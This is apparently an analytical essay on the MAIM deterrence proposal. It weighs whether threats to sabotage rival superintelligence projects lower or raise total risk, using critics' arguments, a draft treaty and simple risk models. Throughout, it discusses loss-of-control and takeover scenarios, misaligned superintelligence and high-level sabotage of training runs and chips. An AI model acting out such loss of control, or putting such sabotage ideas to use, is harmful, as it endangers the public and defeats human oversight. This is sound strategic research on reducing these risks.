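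These authors disagree on whether such a war is an AI risk. In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage lists pre-emptive war and loss of control as two kinds of "AI-related security crises". Mueller's chapter is only about wars between states and sets aside the possibility that AI systems might start one. Mazarr treats war as the main danger of MAIM, and loss of control as one of several perils that more powerful AI will bring gradually. A missile exchange over data centres is not itself an AI catastrophe, so a critic who shows that sabotage threats make war more likely has found a serious drawback but has not shown that the threats raise total risk.

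The dangers of war and of AI acting in unintended ways could overlap. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated military systems on both sides react to each other and do great harm before people can intervene. If a strike on a data centre set off such a war, some of the deaths would result from AI systems doing what nobody had intended.

### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states would have poor information about their rivals' progress, and sudden breakthroughs would tempt them to attack early, even if nobody recommended deterrence. Rehman and colleagues call sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and they regard the threat to stop that pursuit as self-defence.

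AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* supports part of this reply, though its own target is the idea of an American race to superintelligence. It argues that China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and that a race would raise the risks of both war and loss of control. Neither danger depends on a policy of sabotage threats. However, the article is not independent support, because Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers.

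In reply to the concern about war, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be tempted to attack each other's projects anyway, and that the escalation ladder, talks about red lines and inspections would reduce the risk of unjustified escalation. These measures might fail, but they are meant to prevent the early and mistaken attacks that worry the critics.

The reply is less convincing about rushing. It works if states would sabotage each other's projects regardless of what anyone recommended, because a threatened project would have to hurry anyway and MAIM would add little pressure. But if most governments would otherwise leave a rival's project alone, a declared policy of sabotage creates a new fear. The reply therefore depends on MAIM's claim about how states will behave, which Delaney doubts.

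Some of MAIM's measures could increase the pressure to rush. Minor sabotage gives a rival reason to finish before any worse attack. A red line at the start of a recursion spares earlier work from the threat, but it adds pressure at the stage where haste is most dangerous. Under an agreement not to fortify data centres, projects would have to rely mainly on speed and concealment for protection.

Inspections, by contrast, would weaken several links in the chain, because they would let outsiders see the work and show a potential attacker that a project had paused. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, while more minimal forms need no new treaties. Their reply to the charge that MAIM encourages rushing is strong if MAIM includes inspections. Without them, the reply depends on the threatened state concluding that it cannot win, and a state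 that still sees a fair chance of finishing has reason to hurry.

### Resilience and restraint as alternatives

Several of the critics would rather make AI projects hard to attack than threaten to attack them. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would prepare to withstand attacks and accidents by dispersing, hiding and defending its AI facilities, protecting power and water systems, and training people to cope with disruption.

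Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it depends on each side remaining able to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the same history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

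Resilience could also reduce the pressure to hurry. A July 2026 report from RAND argues that, in some plausible futures, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to gamble on an untested system. A credible promise not to attack would also remove the rival's deadline, though Mazarr admits that the two governments don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

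But these strategies would leave much of the chain in place. Neither slows AI development, so ordinary competition would continue to reduce testing. Hiding and dispersing facilities would bring back the secrecy that critics of MAIM complain about, and if China did the same, the United States would find it harder to gather the intelligence that Mazarr wants. Mueller acknowledges a similar conflict in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A country can deter attacks by protecting its projects or reassure its rivals by leaving those projects vulnerable, but it cannot fully do both.

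Mueller also doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, as MAIM would require. The industry is very large, much of it is duplicated, and private companies own most of it. An easier form of reassurance would be for the leading country to stop exaggerating what AGI will do for its military power. Even this would be difficult, because AI companies attract investment with such claims and governments have little influence over what they say.

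Resilience is most dangerous if a project is about to go out of control, because dispersal and strong defences would hinder anyone who tried to stop it. Mazarr can accept this risk because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no sudden leap to dominance. The risk is much greater if a recursion can move as fast as MAIM's proponents expect.

In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes a policy between the two positions. Countries would agree on minimum standards for safety and security, and inspectors would check that developers met them. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips or face trade sanctions. In extreme cases, a coalition of compliant countries could threaten military action. Brundage distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the threat would apply only to violations of well-defined standards. Developers would know how to avoid an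 attack, and careful testing would help protect a project instead of leaving it exposed for longer. The arrangement is close to the version of MAIM with inspections, and it would depend just as heavily on rivals agreeing to inspect each other.

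## The case that sabotage only delays and should back a halt

Some researchers accept that states may sabotage each other's AI projects but doubt that this would stop anyone from building superintelligence. If they are right that sabotage only slows projects, the threats that MAIM describes would change total risk very little. The same systems would arrive somewhat later and be just as dangerous, unless people used the extra time well. None of these researchers puts it quite this way, but the conclusion follows from their view. Several of them would keep the threat and use it to enforce an international halt.

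### Why a damaged project can recover

David Abecassis made this argument in April 2025, in the essay *Refining MAIM* for MIRI. If saboteurs corrupted a training run, the developers would probably notice before it ended, because they track a model's performance closely during pre-training. They could then resume from the last version they saved before the attack. At most, they would lose the progress they had made since that version.

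Attacks on hardware are unlikely to reach enough of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to Abecassis. AI chips would be a harder target because they are in many places, differ in design and belong to different organisations. Operators who saw an attack spreading could switch off the machines it had not yet reached. Missiles and drones are also unlikely to reach enough hardware, and they carry a much greater risk of war. Abecassis has not yet seen sabotage halt AI development altogether in crisis exercises.

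This argument works better for corrupted software than for destroyed equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years, in which case a developer could not quickly replace destroyed equipment. Saved versions of software are also less useful if developers discover the tampering late and cannot tell which versions are clean. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

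### When delay is too weak a threat

Abecassis thinks that delay alone will not deter leaders who believe they are competing for world dominance. In the earlier example, the project costs 10 units and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage can only slow the project and raise its cost to 30 units, the state still gains 70 by going ahead. To deter the state, the threatener would have to add more than 70 units of other damage.

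That other damage would have to hit targets unrelated to the AI project, so the threat would become one of punishment. Abecassis notes that credible threats of denial tend to be more stable than threats of punishment and less likely to escalate. MAIM would therefore lose much of what made it look safer than a threat of war.

Inspections face a similar difficulty. According to the MAIM proposal, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot threaten to attack a violation it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect one. It would have to threaten something it could already find, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, and governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

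A weak threat might still work if leaders are cautious. Abecassis grants that they may refuse to gamble a huge investment even when the average return favours it. But he points out that private companies do most of the work on AI. A government may feel that it takes a risk only if it stops them.

Delay would also be enough if the threatener wanted only to prevent a monopoly. As Delaney observes, a country gains dominance from the gap between its AI and its rivals', and no fixed level of capability guarantees it. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a six-month setback to the American project would roughly close the gap. That would ease the fear of domination, at least for a time, but it would not make anyone less likely to lose control of a superintelligence, because both countries would still reach the dangerous stage, at about the same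 time.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Saboteurs must also convince their rival that they would act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the rival can deter them in turn. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also doubt that an attack would work, since the United States could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere, and they could not convincingly threaten an attack they doubted.

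Another obstacle is that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as unthinkable. If China threatened such an attack, American officials might assume it was bluffing. Delaney notes that many of China's past "final warnings" came to little.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, because that is already their job. They expect attitudes to more drastic measures to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The first argument is persuasive for spying and covert sabotage. The second is a forecast, and even if it is right, attitudes might change too late.

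Hendrycks and Khoja also weaken their own case. To show that deterrence can work without a precise red line, they cite warnings by American generals that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and note that no rival seems eager to find out where the line is. But if that warning deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter the attacks MAIM relies on, which would target American data centres and their power supply.

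The attacks that are easiest to threaten credibly, such as covert hacking, are therefore likely to cause the shortest delays. A rival would be much less likely to believe a threat of an attack that could set its project back by years.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney quantified these doubts by estimating the probability of each step in a sequence, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of the whole sequence.

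| What has to happen | What the estimate assumes | Estimate | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | Nothing further | About 70% | 70% |
| Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | China expects to lose its power | About 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | China expects to lose its power, and its attacks cause the delay | About 60% | 25% |

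Delaney would consider China to have lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party fell or the country ceased to be a great power. Delaney expects Chinese officials to become much more aware of AI's importance, but they may find talk of total dominance too speculative. Influential people in China are also more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

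Delaney finds the strategic case for an attack strong but thinks a government would struggle to bring itself to start one. China might also hold off because it expects to copy or steal American systems quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. An attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but politicians might regard concessions as weakness or hope to continue the work in underground data centres.

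These figures are one author's judgements, and small changes to them make a large difference to the result. It would be 39% if each estimate were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

Delaney's numbers imply a 42% chance that attacks cause a six-month delay, because the second step already includes one. Delaney describes the 25% figure as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but that figure also requires the United States to give way. If it refused, it would still have lost the six months, and it might then hurry to make up the time.

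The calculation also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which American leaders foresee the attacks and never begin to race. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is, or how likely a standoff would be to last for years. Whether a standoff lasted that long would depend on whether each side could verify what the other was doing.

### Why an unregulated standoff might not last

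Barnett and Scher examine that problem in their May 2025 research agenda for MIRI, which describes four possible futures. In one, called "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep their AI systems weak because each fears that its rivals would attack anything stronger. This requires no treaty and might arise by default if sabotage were easy enough. It lasts only while countries can detect and disable a dangerous project within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the level its rivals will tolerate.

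Barnett and Scher think countries can probably do this for now, because the leading projects need many thousands of advanced chips. But if a project could reach a dangerous level by training an existing model a little more, its rivals might get no warning. Repeated sabotage could also become harder, because targets strengthen their defences and saboteurs might eventually run out of methods that work.

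The standoff also requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but vulnerable enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them. A country that improved its defences against criminals might unintentionally destabilise the standoff.

Even a stable standoff would leave some of the danger. If the United States and China could somehow promise credibly not to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher think such a rush would be safer than an arms race but could still produce a misaligned system.

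Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. Countries might also have to delete any AI systems that could automate AI research, though it would be hard to prove they had done so. With enough of these changes, the standoff would resemble what Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They rate the risks of loss of control and war as low in a future with an Off Switch and a halt, and both risks as higher under Threat of Sabotage. However, they concede that an Off Switch would be hard to build, while mutual threats need little cooperation.

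### Attaching the threat to an earlier limit

Abecassis draws a similar conclusion. MAIM's main red line is the start of an intelligence recursion, which comes very late, when a successful project may be close to its goal. He would move the threat to an earlier and more visible stage, such as manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in data centres. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, even though this would delay some of its benefits.

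Delay is more useful when the limit is set earlier. Suppose each attack sets a project back by six months. If rivals notice the project three weeks before it reaches superintelligence, they may have only one chance to act. If they notice it when it has only begun to build a chip factory and needs five more years, they can attack, negotiate and attack again. The project's leaders also have less reason to persist when superintelligence is so far away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence would hold AI progress at the level it had reached when the threats took effect, which is another reason to start early.

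The most detailed version of this plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Abecassis, Barnett and Scher work on the same team at MIRI, so the essay, the research agenda and the treaty represent one school of thought. All three researchers think building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably cause a catastrophe, which helps explain why they put so little value on a short delay.

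Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs, down to a hundredth of that limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could continue to use existing AI services.

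The treaty calls sabotage "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could hack it, seize its chips or destroy its hardware. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to countries that never joined and to those that left. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues say similar treaties often leave such threats unstated, but they prefer to be explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement.

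The treaty would make threats against smaller countries more believable, since the two strongest powers would back those threats. It would do less to make the two powers' threats against each other believable. If China broke the rules, the United States would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state, and it might not be able to rely on China's earlier promise not to retaliate.

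An early limit also requires governments to give up more, because they would have to stop training all leading models and not just avoid a recursion. This strengthens Rehman and colleagues' objection that stopping is about as bad for a state as being attacked. The treaty addresses this objection by requiring everyone else to stop too, but Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to accept this.

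If research continued, a limit on computing power would also only delay AI progress. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues thought its limits would be sufficient if governments adopted them in November 2025, but warned that control would become far harder once AI systems could do much of the work of AI research. Less than a year later, Rendall and colleagues suggested that the early stages of this automation had arguably arrived, given how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents.

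### Whether partial deterrence is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these critics judge MAIM by the wrong test, because it can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Even if a rival pressed on regardless of the threats, they say, the threats could steer it towards safer methods, make it spend money on protecting its project, show how determined it was and help lead to agreements.

Steering is the most promising of these benefits, because it may need only a delay. A six-month setback could be a good reason to choose a safer route to superintelligence, even though it is a poor reason to abandon the goal. If keeping people in charge of the research took three months longer than a recursion, but a recursion provoked attacks that delayed it by six months, the safer route would be quicker. But Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a recursion to fit a decade of progress into a year.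 If it saved that much time, saboteurs would have to threaten a delay of many years to make the safer route attractive.

Learning that a rival is determined is useful to other states only if they can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say these states could then consider "sober next steps". If further sabotage would only cause another delay, those steps would probably involve the wider punishment that Abecassis fears.

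The two sides are closer on agreements than their dispute suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections could eventually support earlier red lines with wider safety margins, which is much what Abecassis wants. But they expect threats to push governments into accepting inspections, while Abecassis doubts that the threats can work until the inspections exist.

They also agree that a long enough delay would be valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for "some years", and Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially, although they fear it would be too short. They therefore disagree largely about whether threats could secure a delay of several years without a treaty. Delaney's figures give only limited support to the idea that they could, since they imply a 42% chance that attacks cause a delay of at least six months, and about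 a 25% chance that attacks do so and the United States then backs down.

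## How much added danger cancels the benefit of delay

Delaney estimates how likely attacks are to delay American AI development. Whether the delay would be worth having depends on how much more dangerous the threats make the AI that developers eventually build. Simple arithmetic shows how much added danger would cancel the benefit. Except for figures credited to a source, the numbers below are made up for illustration.

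### Two projects and one threat

Suppose that two projects, A and B, are racing to build superintelligence, and that only the first system matters because its owner can then stop the other project. Total risk is the sum, over the projects, of each one's chance of finishing first times its risk per system:

*Total risk = (A's chance of finishing first × A's risk per system) + (B's chance of finishing first × B's risk per system)*

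Suppose project A has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does. Project B is less careful, with a 40% chance of finishing first and a 30% risk. Each project contributes 12 percentage points, so the total risk is 24%. If A's government threatens to sabotage B, and the threat cuts B's chance of finishing first to 25% and raises A's to 75%, the total risk falls to 22.5%.

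If the threat also makes B hurry, B's system becomes more dangerous. If the risk from B's system rises from 30% to 36%, the total risk returns to 24%. This one-fifth increase is enough to cancel the benefit, even though the threat has removed more than a third of B's chance of winning.

The benefit is small because somebody still builds superintelligence. The threat only shifts some of the chance of winning from B to A, which lowers total risk in proportion to the difference between their risks. If both systems carried a 25% risk, the total would be 25% whoever won, and any extra haste would only add to it. If A were the more dangerous project, the threat would raise total risk even if B stayed as careful as before. A government that threatens a rival for the sake of safety is therefore assuming that its own project is safer, and its rival may believe the same about itself.

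A's behaviour matters even more than B's once A is the likely winner. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a "Plan B" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States would sabotage China's programme and spend the resulting lead on safety. If A used its lead in this way to cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, B's risk could rise as far as 51% before the total returned to 24%. But if A also hurried, perhaps because B threatened it in return, an increase in A's risk from 20% to 22% would cancel the whole benefit.

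There is a little evidence that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed their opponents were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

### When nobody finishes

The case for threats is stronger if A doesn't gain the chance of finishing first that B loses. Suppose A still has a 60% chance of finishing first and B has 25%, but there is now a 15% chance that neither finishes within ten years. The total risk over those years is 19.5%, and the risk if B finishes first could rise from 30% to 48% before the benefit disappeared. This kind of delay lowers the risk even when both systems are equally dangerous.

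Mutual threats might slow both projects, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect. If A's chance fell to 45% and B's to 25%, the total risk would be 16.5%. Both systems would have to become about 45% more dangerous to bring it back to 24%.

However, a project that misses the ten-year mark may finish in the eleventh year. Counting this possibility adds to the total the 15% chance that nobody finishes in time, multiplied by the risk of whatever someone builds later. If the later system carries a 30% risk, the total is 24% again, so the delay has not reduced the risk. If people use the extra time well and the later risk is 15%, the total is about 22%. A later risk of 40% would bring it to 25.5%, which is worse than making no threat.

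Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes these plans, thinks the later risk could vary at least this widely. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown lasting about a decade. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. But in the plan behind the 15% figure, developers also publish their AI research and governments check each other's projects, and threats of sabotage alone would not make either happen.

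Kokotajlo also explains how a delay could raise the later risk. Countries would keep building data centres during a slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed they might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. People would then have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this build-up to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable structures. Kokotajlo's plan would have countries destroy the new data centres if the agreement collapsed.

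The same problem could affect a sabotage standoff. Saboteurs who spoil training runs leave the chips in place for another attempt. Attacks that destroy the chips would avoid some of this build-up but are more likely to start a war.

### War as a separate entry

A nuclear war that destroyed every large data centre would prevent anyone from finishing an AI project for years, so it would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it would kill a vast number of people.

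Counting expected deaths is one crude way to compare the two dangers. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and a nuclear war 1 billion. The threat in the first example lowers total risk by 1.5 percentage points, which saves 120 million lives on average. An extra 12 percentage points of nuclear-war risk would cancel that benefit. If an AI catastrophe would kill only as many people as the war, an extra 1.5 points would cancel it. People who care about future generations may give more weight to human extinction than a count of deaths implies.

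Only the extra risk of war belongs in this entry, since an AI race could cause a war even if nobody recommended sabotage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect this risk to be low and others to expect it to be high. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they are unlikely to start a war to prevent it. But covert cyberattacks could leave a country weaker than its leaders realise, so that they enter a confrontation they would otherwise have avoided. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war.

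Some people in Washington already take military action seriously. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on former national security adviser Jacob Stokes's proposal about strikes on Chinese data centres. A Chinese strike on American data centres could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missiles it could fire at the United States that Americans would know were not nuclear.

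### A builder who expects sabotage

In the examples so far, the increase in B's risk is simply a number to fill in. A small model can show how large an increase a threat might cause. Imagine a builder that has a dangerous system almost ready and can spend some months making it safer before launching it. The builder chooses how long to wait, knowing that sabotage could end the project at any moment. The model uses these quantities:

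- *T* is the number of months the builder spends on safety work.
- *h* is the monthly rate at which sabotage ends the project.
- *q₀* is the risk per system if the builder launches at once.
- *k* is the monthly rate at which safety work lowers that risk.
- *L* is the builder's loss in a catastrophe. It gains 1 from a safe success and gets 0 if saboteurs end the project.

The project survives *T* months with probability exp(−*hT*), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. By then the risk per system has fallen to *q* = *q₀*·exp(−*kT*). The builder gains 1 from a finished system with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*, so a finished system is worth 1 − (1 + *L*)*q* to the builder on average.

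One more month of safety work has a cost and a benefit. The chance of sabotage costs the builder about *h* times the value of the finished system. The work also lowers *q* by about *kq*, which is worth *k*(1 + *L*)*q*. The builder should launch when these are equal:

*h* × [1 − (1 + *L*)*q*] = *k*(1 + *L*)*q*

Solving for *q* gives the risk per system that the builder chooses:

*q* = *h* / [(*h* + *k*)(1 + *L*)]

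If the answer is higher than *q₀*, the builder launches at once. The table uses a starting risk of 50%, *k* = 0.1 (so safety work halves the risk about every seven months), and *L* = 3. The project's contribution to total risk is its chance of finishing times its risk per system.

| Rate of sabotage (*h*) | Average wait before sabotage | Safety work chosen | Chance of finishing | Risk per system | Total risk from this project |
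|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a month | 50 months | 25 months | 61% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 a month | 20 months | 18 months | 41% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 a month | 5 months | 11 months | 11% | 16.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 a month | 2 months | 9 months | 1% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

A stronger threat always makes the finished system more dangerous, as critics of MAIM fear, but it also makes the project less likely to finish, as supporters hope. When *h* rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the risk per system doubles but the chance of finishing falls by only a third, so total risk goes up. At much higher values of *h*, the project hardly ever finishes, so total risk goes down.

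With these numbers, total risk peaks when *h* is about 0.06, where the average wait before sabotage equals the time the builder spends on safety. Strengthening a threat from 0.02 to anything below about 0.14 makes the project more dangerous. This is a problem for MAIM because the threats a rival is most likely to believe, such as covert hacking, also tend to be the weakest.

How strong a threat must be to lower total risk depends on how quickly safety work succeeds. If safety work were five times slower, total risk would peak at a sabotage rate of about 0.012, and a rate of 0.05 would be enough to lower total risk. This is because the builder would need years to make its system safe, which would give saboteurs far more time to stop it.

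*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a learning rate of 0.086 a month, which is close to the value of *k* in the table. At that rate, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose the rate to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which strict safety rules lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, so it is not a measurement. In Gan's model, slower development also means spending longer with dangerous systems already in use, so delay would increase the risk if people learned nothing from safety research. The builder model leaves out this extra exposure.

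### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The result depends heavily on how much the builder fears a catastrophe. If *L* is 0, the builder cares only about success, and once *h* reaches 0.1, it launches immediately, before saboteurs can act, and total risk is 50%. In this example, strong threats eventually stop the project only if the builder fears a catastrophe more than it values success. A real project would take time to build its system, so saboteurs would have some chance to stop even a reckless builder.

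Some race models differ on the effect of this fear. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger disaster does not make a developer wait longer, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a high enough shared risk rules out endless racing between two firms, although neither firm can sabotage the other in their model.

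The builder is also unrealistically patient. Without a threat, it would work on safety forever, because it would lose nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that it values every outcome about 5% less for each month of waiting, perhaps because of ordinary commercial pressure. Without a threat, it would then launch with a risk of 8.3%. A threat at a rate of 0.05 would raise the risk per system to 12.5% but halve the chance of finishing, so total risk would fall to about 6.3%. For this builder, a threat of any strength lowers total risk. But if the builder discounted outcomes by only 1% a month, the same threat would raise total risk from 2.3% to 4.1%. The threat's two effects balance at a discount of around 2.5% a month.

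This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that the race itself is to blame. A threat is more likely to do harm when the builder would otherwise have taken its time.

The table leaves out one possible benefit of threats, deterrence, because the builder has already paid for its project. If starting a project cost a tenth of the value of a safe success, the builder would not start once *h* rose above about 0.12, and this project would pose no risk. The model assumes that the builder responds to costs and benefits, which is one of the conditions for deterrence that Abecassis lists for MIRI.

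A threat aimed only at unsafe methods could also work better than the table suggests. If a safer method would escape sabotage and be worth 0.3 to the builder on average, after allowing for its slower progress, the builder would switch to it once the threat against the dangerous method passed about 0.045 a month. A fairly weak threat would make the system safer, provided that other states could tell the methods apart and kept their word not to sabotage the safer one.

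Threats would be less useful if the builder could rebuild after sabotage. If it behaved as in the table but always recovered and finished with the same risk per system, total risk would equal the risk per system. Total risk would then rise from 4.2% in the first row to 20.8% in the last, so stronger threats would always be worse. A builder that knew it could recover would hurry less, but sabotage would still reduce total risk much less than the table implies.

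The table also leaves out rivals. Suppose that whenever saboteurs end this project, a rival finishes instead, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Total risk then rises from about 10% at a sabotage rate of 0.02 to almost 20% at a rate of 0.2, because sabotage more often replaces a fairly careful builder with a more dangerous one. The table omits war too, which would probably become more likely as sabotage grew more severe.

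### Delaney's three scenarios

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* contains a published attempt at a similar comparison. Delaney does not assign numbers to it, but describes three possible outcomes and what the value of each depends on:

| Scenario | What happens | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM escalates | A war between the United States and China goes nuclear | How bad the war would be, especially for the long-term future |
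| MAIM succeeds | The two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown | The chance of solving alignment with the extra time, times the value of a future they share |
| China does not attack | The United States races to superintelligence alone | The chance of solving alignment without the extra time, times the value of a future the United States dominates |

Some invented numbers show why people who accept these scenarios could still disagree. Suppose that threats lead either to a successful slowdown or to a nuclear war, and that a nuclear war is as bad as failing to solve alignment, that is, failing to find a way to prevent misalignment. The final column shows the highest chance of nuclear war at which threats would still be better than an American race.

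| Chance of solving alignment with a slowdown | Chance in an American race | Value of a shared future compared with an American-led one | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | Equal | 41% |
| 85% | 50% | 70% as good | 16% |
| 95% | 90% | Equal | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 70% as good | None |

Someone who thinks alignment will probably be easy has little to gain from a slowdown and should accept very little risk of war to get one. Someone who expects a race to fail half the time could accept much more, and someone who thinks humanity could recover from a nuclear war but not from losing control of superintelligence might accept still more.

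Delaney's three scenarios leave out the outcome that most worries MAIM's critics, in which threats make a project hurry without stopping it or starting a war. Delaney says less extreme outcomes are possible, including a limited war or a continuing race that nobody wins. Including such outcomes would make threats look worse if they often made projects hurry, and better if states often slowed down without a formal agreement.

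The comparison also affects what governments should do now. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can watch and sabotage them without resorting to missiles. People who prefer the race should want protected data centres and a credible threat of severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to support better ways to verify agreements and more alignment research, which would shorten any pause that proved necessary.

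### The quantities in dispute

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about several quantities in these calculations. Evidence could narrow most of the disagreements, but the value of a shared future is partly a moral and political judgement.

| Quantity | One view | An opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that sabotage stops a project for years | Hendrycks and Khoja think fragile supply chains make this achievable | Abecassis expects developers to recover quickly |
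| Extra danger from haste and secrecy | Hendrycks and Khoja expect states that cannot win to hold back | Mazarr expects states to see finishing early as a defence |
| How much states would hurry without threats | Hendrycks and colleagues expect a reckless race | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no such race in 2025 |
| Risk from systems that developers finish later | Hendrycks and Khoja hope the delay will lead to inspections and safer development | Abecassis expects a short delay to change little without a halt |
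| Extra chance of war | Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation and talks would keep it down | Rehman and colleagues fear a hair-trigger standoff |
| Value of a future shared with China | Some people would be content with one | Others would accept more danger to avoid it |

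## What race models predict about speed and safety under threat

The earlier example showed a builder reacting to sabotage but left out how its rivals would respond to the builder. In a real race, how careful each side is depends on what the other does. Several published mathematical models describe such races, in which competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Most leave out sabotage, but they are still useful here because safety in them depends on the size of the lead, what rivals know about each other and how a shared disaster affects their choices, and sabotage could change all of these.

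### How a narrow lead reduces safety

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

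A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake if these are equal, so the leader can be sure of winning at a safety level of

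*s* = Δ / *e*

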